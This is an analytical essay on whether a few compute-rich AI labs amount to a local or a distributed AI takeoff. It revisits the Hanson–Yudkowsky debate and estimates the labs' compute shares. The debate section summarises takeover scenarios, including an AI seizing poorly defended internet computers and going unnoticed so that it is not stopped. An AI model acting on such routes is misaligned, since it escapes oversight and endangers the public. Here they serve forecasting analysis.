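# Do a few compute-rich AI labs amount to a local or a distributed takeoff?

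## What the 2008 debate meant by a local or a global takeoff

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In November and December 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, who then shared the blog *Overcoming Bias*, argued about who would come out ahead in a takeoff. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, expected a local takeoff, in which one project gains more ability than the rest of the world combined. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expected a global takeoff, in which many firms and countries advance together and trade with each other. Writers also call a global takeoff "distributed", as Yudkowsky did in a 2013 technical report with a section titled "Local versus Distributed Intelligence Explosions".

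*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprinted the posts along with the transcript of a live rematch at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a sudden jump in an AI's ability. He wrote that most people who doubted the jump questioned its speed, but Hanson questioned whether it would be local, and near the end of the 2008 exchange Hanson called locality the real sticking point.

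Eighteen years later, about five firms with enormous computing resources build the most capable AI models. This outcome doesn't neatly fit either man's picture, because it involves more than a single project but falls far short of the broad community of developers that Hanson had in mind.

### The labs and their machines

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains some of the most capable current AI models. The five labs are OpenAI (GPT models), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), Meta, and SpaceX's AI division (Grok), which was formerly a separate company called xAI.

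A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. A training run is the computation that sets them. The lab feeds the model huge amounts of text, images and practice problems, and software adjusts the parameters a little after each batch so that the model's answers improve. A large run can last months and needs a training cluster, a group of specialised chips, often many thousands, with links fast enough for all of them to work on a single calculation. People in the industry use "compute" to mean the computing power used for training, for researchers' experiments and for running finished models for customers.

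Labs use different chips, so analysts measure their computing power in H100-equivalents. One unit is the power of one H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and a newer chip that does three times as much work counts as three. The largest owners of data centres, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, are called hyperscalers. Google and Meta have frontier labs of their own, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic get much of their compute from other companies' data centres.

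### A small project that outruns the world

The 2013 book opens with a post of 12 November 2008 in which Hanson asked his readers to imagine they were venture capitalists considering a business plan from a firm called UberTool Corp. The firm has found a set of tools that help to improve one another, and it plans to spend millions on a burst of mutual improvement. It may sell some minor patents along the way, but it will keep its main improvements in-house until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Three days later he applied the example to AI, asking why anyone should believe that a small team of AI minds could do the same thing if nobody would believe UberTool.

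On 1 December, Yudkowsky claimed that AI development would probably at some point produce a "fast, local increase in capability". By fast he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The resulting AI would be far smarter than anything else around and could quickly develop technology that would take humans decades. He expected recursive self-improvement to drive the increase. An AI that can improve its own design gets better at finding the next improvement, much as savings grow faster when the saver reinvests the interest.

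That explains the speed of the takeoff, but he had a separate argument for why it would be local, based on the state of AI research in 2008. Each project wrote its own code around its own design, and hardly anyone loaded one program's learned knowledge into another. If that continued, an AI's improvements to itself would stay within its own project, and so would the further improvements they made possible.

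On 11 December Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years rather than weeks. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that maintaining security for two years would be difficult but hardly unheard of. So even the slower scenario depended partly on the AI going unnoticed.

Yudkowsky's scenario also started small. In one example, a half-sophisticated AI on a cluster of a thousand processors speeds itself up by seizing badly defended computers on the internet, or just by renting a bigger cloud. He suspected that a desktop computer of the time could hold a mind about as formidable as a human one. At Jane Street he borrowed someone else's phrase for the scenario, "a brain in a box in a basement". He imagined a programming team, much like the would-be AI teams of 2011, that finds some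 deep new insights, combines them with other scientists' published work, and goes down to the basement to work. *Foom & Doom 1*, a later essay on the same family of scenarios, also describes a small team, very little compute, and a timescale of days, weeks or at most months.

Hanson made the small start part of his definition. In 2014 he described a local explosion as a case where a single project, using only a tiny fraction of world resources, builds a single machine that soon takes over the world. At the start, one ordinary person with the usual tools can generally beat the machine, but perhaps a few weeks later nobody can. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes a fuller version from Hanson's book on brain emulation that explains how this could happen. The team finds one big innovation in the architecture of its AI, uses it to find several related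 ones, and so makes the AI better than the whole rest of the world at innovating, stealing resources, or some mixture of the two. The team has to find the innovations first and keep them secret for long enough.

In November 2008 Hanson considered the chance that a single AI, written by hand, would change suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it below 1 per cent, and he read Yudkowsky as putting it above 10 per cent.

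### Many small innovations in a large economy

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart published a plan to use computers to augment human intellect, including that of the people who build computer tools, and he then led a skilled team on that plan for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used any of them. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, even though it had seemed as likely as any small group to get ahead of everyone else through a head start in tools that improve tools.

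Hanson thought that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of people who build and use tools. So he did not think Engelbart had missed some crucial idea, and he doubted that even traveling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software would have made much difference.

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have beaten the world, but he gave a different explanation, which is more useful for judging a present-day lab. A word processor makes typing easier but doesn't help with the hard part of writing, which happens in the brain, so the gain barely feeds back into further gains. A boost of 50 per cent might lead to a further 10 per cent, then 1 per cent, and then nothing more. A team also gains little from improving itself if most of its progress comes from outside. If it produces only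 1 per cent of the progress it uses, a 50 per cent improvement in its own productivity raises its actual speed by half of one per cent, which is easy to miss among ordinary variations. To get a local foom, Yudkowsky wrote, a project has to take over as much as possible of the process that drives it. Engelbart's office could not do this, but a machine that could itself do more and more of the outside world's intellectual work might.

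On 3 December, Yudkowsky tried to describe Hanson's alternative, warning that he might be attacking a straw man. There would be a large and diverse population of AIs, each very good in its own domain but none better than a person at everything. They and their owners would trade knowledge and skills widely. The whole economy would improve itself in a way that no single member could alone, and the gains would flow to suppliers and trading partners. Growth would still look like compound interest, but with a much shorter doubling time. Three days later, Hanson quoted parts of this outline and defended it. He argued that visionaries take incompatible approaches, but that commercial software developers try much harder to match standards and share sources, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that do this.

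The next day he sketched his own scenario, in which a large community of AI developers with real customers mostly keep to common architectural standards, share common content and compete for market share. He thought the AI sector as a whole might then grow very quickly, with something like the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry, but he found it hard to see one project getting far ahead of the others.

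Hanson used "architecture" to mean a system's most important and least modular features, and "content" to mean its many small modular ones. If AIs improve mainly by accumulating content, many developers who share it will gather it faster than one who doesn't. If most of the improvement comes from a few architectural insights, one team might find them first. Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each of which doubles a system's effectiveness and gives the team just enough extra power to find the next, would multiply its effectiveness by about a million (2 to the power of 20), and he judged that nowhere near enough to overtake the world. Yudkowsky replied at Jane Street that one or two insights might be enough, since chimpanzees have nearly the same brain areas as humans yet play no real part in the economy.

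Hanson also thought that the first human-level machines would probably be emulations, copies of particular human brains in software. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later account of the debate, points out that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading, which makes Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008. The AI researcher Paul Christiano later took over the gradualist side. His 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds* used some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones. Even Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. But a takeoff can be fast without being local, and Hanson allowed that the whole world economy might speed up a great deal.

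### Where five large labs fall

None of the five labs meets the starting condition of the single-project picture, because they employ large staffs, spend billions of dollars on compute, and sell their models to the public long before any takeoff. Hanson's estimate of less than 1 per cent therefore doesn't cover the case where one of them pulls away from all the others next year, though that would be an enormous event.

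Hanson was right on one point. No basement team with a modest cluster built today's AI, and Yudkowsky's guess that a desktop might be enough looks poor as an account of how people would first get there. But this doesn't rule out a local takeoff. Engelbart's team fell short because nearly all the progress it used came from outside. A lab with thousands of researchers and a huge cluster may well produce a much larger share of its own progress, so size could make a local takeoff by a large company more plausible, even though it makes one by a small team less so.

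The labs fit Hanson's picture only in part. They have customers and compete for market share, as he said developers would, but five labs are very few for a "large community". Each lab also sells general models that can write software, translate a contract and discuss a medical scan, which looks more like what Yudkowsky expected. He had argued that human-like performance at one difficult job would require a whole mind that could learn many other jobs as well.

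As Hanson recalled it, the motion at Jane Street was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger fraction of the world than the first movers in farming or industry had. Because "first movers" is plural, five labs that jointly came to dominate the world economy would prove the motion right, even if none of them had outgrown the other four, let alone everyone else. That outcome would not be a local takeoff by the stricter test, which requires one project to outgrow the rest of the world combined.

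The closest parallel in the debate to today's labs is a possibility that Yudkowsky raised in passing on 27 November 2008, about nanotechnology rather than AI. He wrote that nanotechnology might develop like the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, with one country gaining a huge, perhaps temporary, advantage at huge cost. The other possibilities he listed were that it would develop like computers, smoothly and across many countries, or that a small group would turn an early advantage into a runaway lead.

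## Which observations would tell the two pictures apart

Having only five firms doesn't show that a local takeoff is coming, because plenty of ordinary industries are also dominated by a few firms. Airbus and Boeing build most of the world's large passenger jets, and nobody expects either of them to outgrow the rest of the world combined. Each buys engines and parts from many other companies, each has a rival that can respond to its next aircraft, and a better wing doesn't help either of them take over banking. Whether the AI labs are in the same position depends on things like how much they rely on other companies, whether rivals can respond to their advances, and whether those advances help them take over other industries.

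### Lumpy services and large firms

In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson compared fears about AI with an older fear about capitalism. Marx and Engels expected one monopolist to dominate each industry, and the monopolists to merge into a few firms that ran everything. Hanson wrote that most scholars today don't think unregulated firms would grow that large. According to economists who study "make versus buy", firms tend to do better making something themselves when it has to fit closely with their core decisions, or when a useful contract with an outsider is hard to write. Without such reasons to be big, smaller firms tend to be more efficient.

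Hanson calls progress "lumpy" when it arrives in a few big pieces rather than many small ones, and he had long treated lumpy innovation as the main reason to expect a local takeoff. In 2019 he applied the word to tasks as well, after reading a report by the technologist Eric Drexler. Drexler expected advanced AI to consist of many separate services, such as translation, planning or software testing, often from separate firms. Even learning to do a new task would be a separate service. A service is lumpy in this sense if it covers a wide range of tasks and would work much worse if split up.

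Hanson quoted critics who expected large lumps. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that in vision and language, a single system trained on the whole task had beaten systems that people had divided into parts. He expected one unified agent to outperform a collection of services at most tasks once somebody could build it. Another critic argued that if many services need similar faculties, merging them is more efficient. Hanson answered that even the best machine-learning systems of the day had a lot of internal structure, and that systems with a much wider scope would need more.

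The critics were closer to the truth about the product, because each frontier lab now sells one general model for work that Drexler would have divided among dozens of services. But several firms can compete to sell much the same general model, so this kind of product doesn't imply that one firm will dominate the industry. Hanson's economics still applies to everything around the model, including the chips, the data centres and the customers.

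### The list both men accepted

In "Friendliness Factors", posted on 16 November 2008, Hanson asked readers to imagine several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or cell phone. He listed factors that affect how much better the best firm would be than the second best, the average and the worst.

Yudkowsky disliked the post's title because he used "Friendly" for an AI with good values, and he wrote that it should have been "Local vs. Global Takeoff". But after Hanson reworded a sentence, Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and proposed more. Hanson incorporated many of these suggestions into the list of fifteen factors that the two men printed in 2013. The list is a good place to start because both men contributed to it and agreed on it years before anyone trained a large language model, so neither could have chosen the factors to suit the labs of 2026.

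Success is more unequal when competitors start with unequal resources, when earlier wins help a firm win again (Hanson called this cumulative advantage), and when a firm can seize something for much less than it is worth and then defend it. It is also more unequal when competitors work for longer or spend more before anyone evaluates them. Yudkowsky added exclusivity as a factor. Many firms can use a good design at once unless patents prevent it, but an AI that takes over badly defended computers can keep other AIs out of them.

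Hanson wrote that with more competitors, the best beats the second best by less but beats the average by more. Suppose each firm's quality is an independent draw from a bell curve. Among five firms, the best beats the second best by 0.67 standard deviations on average and beats the mean by 1.16. Among fifty firms, the figures are 0.39 and 2.25. In this model, luck alone gives the leader of five firms a wider margin over its nearest rival than the leader of fifty would have. Lumpy design can widen the margin further, because quality then depends on a few crucial choices that one firm may get right and the others wrong.

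Three factors involve customers. Firms that adapt to different niches may all survive. Demand may react strongly or weakly to quality. Users may also want whatever product other users have, even if it isn't the best. Economists call this a network effect.

Other factors hold the leader back or help the rest keep up. When firms need inputs from each other, the winner's suppliers also gain. Leaks let rivals copy the best design, and shared standards help them understand what has leaked. Firms that own big stakes in one another mind less if another firm wins, so they tolerate more inequality but also share more information. Antitrust law can stop a few firms from winning too much, but laws that stop firms from sharing standards or inputs can increase inequality. Hanson thought that leaks mattered most in the past. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, whereas the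 first farmers and the first industrialists gained much smaller advantages, mainly because information had become harder to contain.

Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed about what to look at but expected to see very different things. Yudkowsky focused mostly on cumulative advantage and two factors he added, structure variance and recursivity. Structure variance means that results differ more when the competitors' designs differ more. Recursivity is how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its own next round of work or changes its own structure. He thought these explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and that he saw no more cumulative advantage in AIs than in human teams with good tools.

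Yudkowsky's remaining suggestions were mostly about intentions and politics. Competitors share more when they have the same values, and less when they think of the contest as a race to the Holy Grail. They end up less unequal if they can make binding agreements to divide the proceeds, if some of them don't want to be on top, or if a successful competitor splits into several independent ones.

### Seven tests

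These factors sort into six tests: the division of resources, the size of the lead, dependence on others, the leakage of know-how, recursivity, and outside restraint or agreement. A seventh test, growth in the whole economy, comes from Hanson's forecast rather than his list. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to one of his later posts, quotes his forecast that, if past trends continue, the world economy will go through a transition lasting about a decade some time in the next few centuries, and may then double every few months or faster. It now doubles about every fifteen years, or 4.7 per cent growth a year.

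A lead measured in months represents more progress when the field moves faster. If the whole field speeds up tenfold, a three-year lead is worth thirty years of progress at the old speed. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical cases that one project could gain a decisive advantage even in a gradual takeoff. He withdrew the main argument in his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. There he wrote that if the leading project makes only a small fraction of general progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century. A constant lead during an acceleration would therefore be strong evidence for the local picture, even though it would look flat on a chart.

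Neither man put numbers on the factors, so the thresholds in the table are this report's own. They are partly arbitrary, and a result just above or below one shouldn't count for much. The exception is the threshold of one half for a single project's resources, which follows from the definition of a local takeoff.

| Test | Local | Distributed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division of resources | One project controls more than half of the world's AI compute | No project controls more than 10 per cent, and the top five together control less than half | A few projects control most of it, but none controls more than half |
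| Size of lead | The leader is more than two years ahead, or keeps its lead in months while progress speeds up | Many developers catch up within six months, and the leader often changes | A few labs stay within six months of each other, with everyone else at least a year behind |
| Dependence on others | A project could keep improving for two years without outside chips, power, data centres or money | Losing a major supplier would stall any project within months, and suppliers take a large part of the gains | A lab depends on one or two partners that share its fortunes, and the group could manage without anyone else |
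| Leakage of know-how | Most major improvements stay inside one project for more than two years | Most reach dozens of developers within a year | Most reach the other large labs within a year, but few developers beyond them |
| Recursivity | One project's AI makes more than half of the progress that the project uses, and its lead grows as a result | AI tools speed up research by similar amounts at many organisations | Several labs speed themselves up at similar rates, and outsiders fall behind |
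| Outside restraint or agreement | No government or group of rivals could stop the leader, or one government merges the labs | Law or agreements keep many developers in business and give them access to new methods | A cartel or a licensing system reserves advanced work for a few labs |
| Economy-wide growth | One project's output multiplies while the rest of the world grows at about its old rate | World output doubles in under five years, and most countries and industries share the gain | World growth speeds up, but a few labs and their partners take more than half of the added income |

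The "neither" column describes a few labs that are close to each other and far ahead of everyone else, which is different from a midpoint between one winner and many competitors.

The tests also interact, so the rows shouldn't simply be added up. To win a local takeoff, a project has to gain something important, keep it from its rivals and have the means to use it. A distributed result on leakage can therefore outweigh local results on compute and recursivity, because rivals would soon have whatever the leader's machines discovered. Fast economic growth does little to outweigh local results, because the world could share several years of rapid growth before one project pulled ahead.

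### Who counts as one competitor

The table refers to "a project", which could mean a single model, a lab, a lab together with its cloud partners and investors, or a whole country. An analyst can reach almost any answer by choosing among these definitions.

The same distribution of chips can give different results depending on whether compute is counted by lab, by bloc or by country. Suppose ten American labs each control 6 per cent of the world's AI compute, using machines owned by two cloud companies that serve five labs each. Counting by lab gives a distributed result, since no lab has more than 10 per cent and the top five have only 30. Grouping the labs with their cloud partners gives two blocs of 30 per cent each, which fits the "neither" column. Counting by country gives a local result, since the United States controls 60 per cent.

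Yudkowsky's case for a local takeoff depended on improvements staying inside one project, so the right unit of analysis is the largest group that pools its unreleased improvements and acts on one set of decisions. For now that is usually a lab. A cloud partner belongs in the unit if it can direct the lab's computers or use its unreleased work, but not if it only rents out a building. A country belongs only if its government can and does make the labs act together. A single model was the natural unit in 2008, when Yudkowsky imagined an AI rewriting itself, but it fits less well now that a whole lab's staff and machines help produce each new model.

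It also matters what the unit has to concentrate. Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* (2024) separates three things that people often conflate. Development is concentrated if a few actors build most of the leading models. Service provision is concentrated if a few companies run the models for everyone else, which may not be true even when development is concentrated, because a developer can license its model to many hosts. Control is concentrated if a few people decide what the AI systems do. In October 2024, Barnett saw clear signs that development was concentrated and moderately strong evidence that service provision was, but he saw control as fairly diffuse because so many users were setting the tasks. People can therefore correctly describe AI as highly concentrated or highly decentralised, depending on which of the three they mean.

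A commenter objected that whoever owns the model and the hardware can cut everybody else off, and expected this to happen during a takeoff. Barnett compared renting a model to renting an Amazon server. Amazon could in principle take the server back, but it depends on its customers' money, so it lets them run what they like. Contracts and law might protect AI users as they protect bank depositors. He granted that control might turn out to have been more concentrated than it looked, for instance if a government nationalised the labs.

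The reply works well for ordinary business but is weakest for a takeoff. A lab needs customers as long as their payments are worth more to it than the compute they use. If its AI could earn or discover more by working for the lab itself, the need for customers would restrain the lab less. Hanson's imaginary UberTool kept its best tools in-house for this reason. The number of users is therefore poor evidence of diffuse control. We would learn more from seeing a lab move compute from paying customers to its own research, or hold back its best models for long periods.

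### How others have scored the debate

Several people have tried to judge who was right, and their answers depend heavily on what they counted. The most thorough attempt is *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 LessWrong post. For each prediction in the 2013 book that had since been tested by strong evidence, it asked whether a reader of Yudkowsky or a reader of Hanson would have been more surprised by what happened. It concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, though it allowed for anything from a tie to a clear win for him.

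Yudkowsky was right on two of the five questions that are easier to judge. Hanson had praised Cyc, a project to hand-write a huge database of common sense as logical facts, but today's leading models don't use it. He had also thought brain emulations slightly more likely to arrive first. Hanson was right on the other three. He had expected developers to settle on similar designs and share learned content, he had expected improvements in one project to help others, and he had given more weight to computing power. The post's main example on the last point is AlexNet, the image-recognition system that started the deep-learning boom in 2012. Its methods were mostly old, but graphics chips let its makers train a far larger network than they otherwise could have.

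Commenters disputed some of these judgments, and the one about learned content matters most for locality. One commenter wrote that labs mostly train each new language model from scratch and that two such models have almost no way to exchange what they have learned, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Others replied that people can train one model on another's outputs, or merge models by averaging their parameters if the models share an early stretch of training. The post conceded that AIs weren't trading knowledge with each other but gave Hanson the point because human developers were.

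Tallying the five predictions also treats them as equally relevant. The ones about Cyc and brain emulation are evidence of the two men's judgement, but give almost no evidence about whether a takeoff would be local. The two about sharing bear directly on that question and favour Hanson, though one is disputed. The result on computing power rules out a cheap start in a basement, but the need for so much computing power may help a rich lab stay ahead.

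Yudkowsky cited different evidence. The post quotes his later remark that reality had landed "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer", because GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, was simpler in design and more general than he had argued such systems would be. Hanson, he said, had expected to need separate training for many specific domains. The post says a search of the book didn't turn up one of the arguments that Yudkowsky recalled making. But Yudkowsky did argue for general minds during the debate, so generality should count in his favour. It doesn't show whether a takeoff is local or distributed, though, because five labs can each have a general model.

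Hanson proposed looking at citations instead. If AI research is unusually lumpy, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of them. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, he reported that citations are about equally lumpy in every academic field, and not very lumpy in any. He accepted that AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, was a lump, but thought it was in line with the previous seventy years of computing. But if citations are about equally lumpy in every field, they may not measure the lumpiness of research at all. Hanson partly conceded this in the interview, saying that fields might differ in some more fundamental way that citations don't capture.

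The more recent *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) starts from an earlier estimate that better methods made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues swapped individual components in and out of small models and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same quality. Most changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together cut it by less than a factor of ten.

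Most of the rest came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale. One was the move from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. The other was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The Transformer contributed a factor of 352 and the new rule a factor of 3.7, together 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is long, since their largest models had only about 29 million parameters.

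If the result holds, Hanson was wrong to expect AI progress to consist mostly of small innovations. Yet the largest innovation of the period, the Transformer, didn't produce a local takeoff, because its discoverers published it and everyone else adopted it. A large innovation can let one project pull ahead, but whether it does depends on how much leaks to other projects. The study also found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8 times to 29 times as the target quality rose. A large lab would therefore have gained more from the published idea than a small one, which tends to produce a club of large labs.

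### Evidence from before a threshold

All of this evidence comes from before any takeoff, but Yudkowsky's claim was about what happens once an AI becomes good enough at improving AI. A quiet decade before that point can't refute his claim, just as a pile of uranium that stays cool below its critical mass doesn't show that a larger pile would stay cool.

*Foom & Doom 1* takes the objection further than most. It predicts that language models will never reach superintelligence, and that someone will eventually discover a different learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human cortex. Training it might take a single consumer gaming chip. Getting from a version that seems irrelevant to one far beyond human ability might take zero to thirty person-years of work, and the takeoff could be sharp and local even without recursive self-improvement. On this view, measuring the five labs and their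 data centres tells us little about how the takeoff will go, because they have little to do with it.

The logic is sound, but if nothing before the threshold can count against a local takeoff, then nothing before it can count in favour either, including a lab that doubles its lead next year. The case for a local takeoff has to rest on other grounds, such as the example of the human brain. Evidence from before the threshold can still shift the odds a little, without refuting the local view, when the rival view predicted it. Suppose that huge investment in AI before any takeoff was twice as likely if the takeoff will be gradual and shared as if it will be sudden and local. Someone who gave the local view a 90 per cent chance should then lower that to about 82 per cent, and someone who started at 50 should drop to 33.

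If the new algorithm needed only a gaming chip, today's division of compute and dependence on chip suppliers would hardly matter, but leakage and the size of the lead would matter more than ever. *Foom & Doom 1* expects the crucial research to come from people who experiment with toy models and publish openly, and expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to train the result. One of them could still win if it got from a toy model to superintelligence before the others copied the method. To find out, someone would have to repeat the leakage and lead tests at the time, with thresholds in days or weeks instead of years.

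## How the world's AI computing power is divided

A takeoff counts as local on the division-of-resources test only if one project controls more than half of the world's AI compute. Different companies rank first depending on whether an analyst counts the chips a company owns or the chips its lab uses.

### Owning chips and using them

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Its earlier estimates for the same dates were about two-thirds and about 60 per cent. A double-counting error probably explains most of the difference. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the group had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category, which inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent. Correcting the total from 21 million to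 20 million raises a two-thirds share to 70 per cent.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad. Counting by location instead of by owner, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put 72 per cent of the compute delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

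Hyperscalers mainly rent their chips to other companies, supply their own AI labs, and run AI inside older products, such as the systems that choose which advertisements and videos people see. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not establish which of these three uses takes the most chips. Amazon and Microsoft own huge numbers of chips, but their in-house labs appear to be well behind Google's and Meta's. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use.

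Counting a parent company's chips as its lab's is a common mistake. Judged by chip ownership, Google DeepMind would seem to have nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI, and Meta's lab about a third more than OpenAI. But when Epoch AI estimated how much compute each lab uses, OpenAI was slightly ahead of Google DeepMind and well ahead of Meta.

### What the five labs use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave the estimates of use in September. They cover everything a lab has available for research, training and running its models, including idle chips.

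| Lab | Central estimate, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range | Share of the five labs' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | 19% |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | 16% |
| SpaceX's AI division | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | 10% |

OpenAI's figure is based on the data-centre capacity it reported, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Converting power into computing power requires knowing which chips are in use, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia had sold a few months before. A server with H100s draws about 1,275 watts per chip. One with newer GB200s draws about 1,833 watts per chip, but each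 chip does two and a half times the work. Epoch AI also assigns a 10 per cent chance that OpenAI's gigawatts included cooling and other overheads, in which case it had fewer chips. As a check, Epoch AI worked backwards from OpenAI's reported cloud bill and got a figure of 1.64 million.

Anthropic hasn't published such figures. The estimate of 1.19 million H100-equivalents starts from a leaked memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. As a competitor, OpenAI may have had reasons to skew that number. Epoch AI multiplied it by about 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt, which allows for the less efficient Amazon chips that probably made up half of Anthropic's fleet. One Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, accounts for about 0.47 million, so the total can't be very small. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much on compute in 2025 as OpenAI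 did. If compute were proportional to spending, Anthropic would have had about 0.73 million, which is below the estimate's range. Cheaper chips and a late burst of growth could explain the discrepancy, or the estimate could be too high.

Epoch AI estimated the computing power of Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab by subtracting the share each lab doesn't get from its parent company's total. Google owned nearly 5 million H100-equivalents, and about 3.4 million were probably installed and running. Google's finance chief had said that half of its AI compute served the cloud business. Epoch AI guessed that DeepMind's models used 35 per cent of that half and 57 per cent of the other, or 46 per cent of the whole, but the true share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. For Meta, Epoch AI estimated that the lab gets about half of the company's 1.7 million running H100-equivalents, plus a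 little rented capacity. This split is based partly on off-hand remarks by analysts on a podcast, and Epoch AI admits it is rough.

The figure for SpaceX is the least uncertain, because the company has said a good deal about Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, its two sites near Memphis. They supplied about 0.55 million, and smaller sites and cloud contracts added perhaps 0.06 million. The documentation gives a total of 0.64 million, negligibly higher than the announcement's, apparently because it includes a one-in-three chance that part of the next phase was already running.

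These are still the latest estimates for each lab, but the labs' order has probably changed since. In May 2026 SpaceX, the smallest of the five, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 0.28 million H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, the third largest. SpaceX was also expanding fast enough to have about 1.1 million left for its own use by the middle of the year. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*), so the gap between them has probably narrowed.

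### How concentrated that is

Together the five labs used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the world total is uncertain because it depends on which chips are counted. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total at about 20 million if it includes every chip sold by the end of 2025, which makes the labs' share 31 per cent. But buyers need time to install chips. If they take three months, about 16 million were running and the labs' share was 38 per cent. If they take six, about 12 million were running and the share was 51 per cent.

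The low figure is too low because it divides running chips by a total that includes some not yet installed. The high figure is probably too high, because a six-month delay would also mean that fewer of Google's and Meta's chips were running, and the estimates for their labs depend on that number. Recalculating those two labs with the longer delay brings the five labs' total down to about 5.7 million, or 47 per cent of 12 million. The best single figure is 38 per cent. If the errors in the five estimates are independent, the total is probably between 5.2 and 7.5 million, or 33 to 47 per cent of 16 million. But nearly all these numbers come from one research group, so a shared mistake could make several of them too high or too low together.

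The Herfindahl index measures how unevenly the five divide their part. One squares each firm's percentage share and adds up the results:

28.4² + 25.8² + 19.4² + 16.3² + 10.0² ≈ 2,200

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 4.5. The maximum for five labs is 5, so they are close to equal in size. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission treated a market as highly concentrated if it scored above 1,800. The five labs are above that threshold, but the equivalent number of firms is more informative because any five firms would exceed 1,800. Even five of equal size would score 2,000.

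The error ranges don't change this much. The most even split they allow gives an index of about 2,060, equivalent to 4.9 equal firms. The most uneven split, with Google DeepMind at the top of its range and the other four labs at the bottom of theirs, gives about 2,810, or 3.6 equal firms. Even then, Google DeepMind would have only 44 per cent of the five labs' computing power, and a much smaller share of the world total.

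An index for the whole world is far lower. With 16 million as the base, the five labs contribute only about 325 points. Even if users as big as OpenAI held all the remaining compute, the total would be just under 1,000. The worldwide index is the right one for judging whether a takeoff would be local, while the index for the five labs is more useful for judging whether a lab has rivals of its own size.

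The division among the five also barely changed during 2025, although their total compute grew about fourfold. Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2024 add up to about 1.5 million, and the index was about 2,200 then too. Google DeepMind was slightly ahead of OpenAI in those estimates, with 0.42 million to 0.39 million. The 2024 figures are rougher still, so it isn't certain that the lead changed hands.

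These figures count chips by their specifications on paper, and real performance can differ. In one year, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its compute grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, because newer systems also have better memory and faster links between chips. Counting H100-equivalents may therefore understate how far ahead a lab with newer systems is.

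### The rest of the world's compute, and how a lab divides its own

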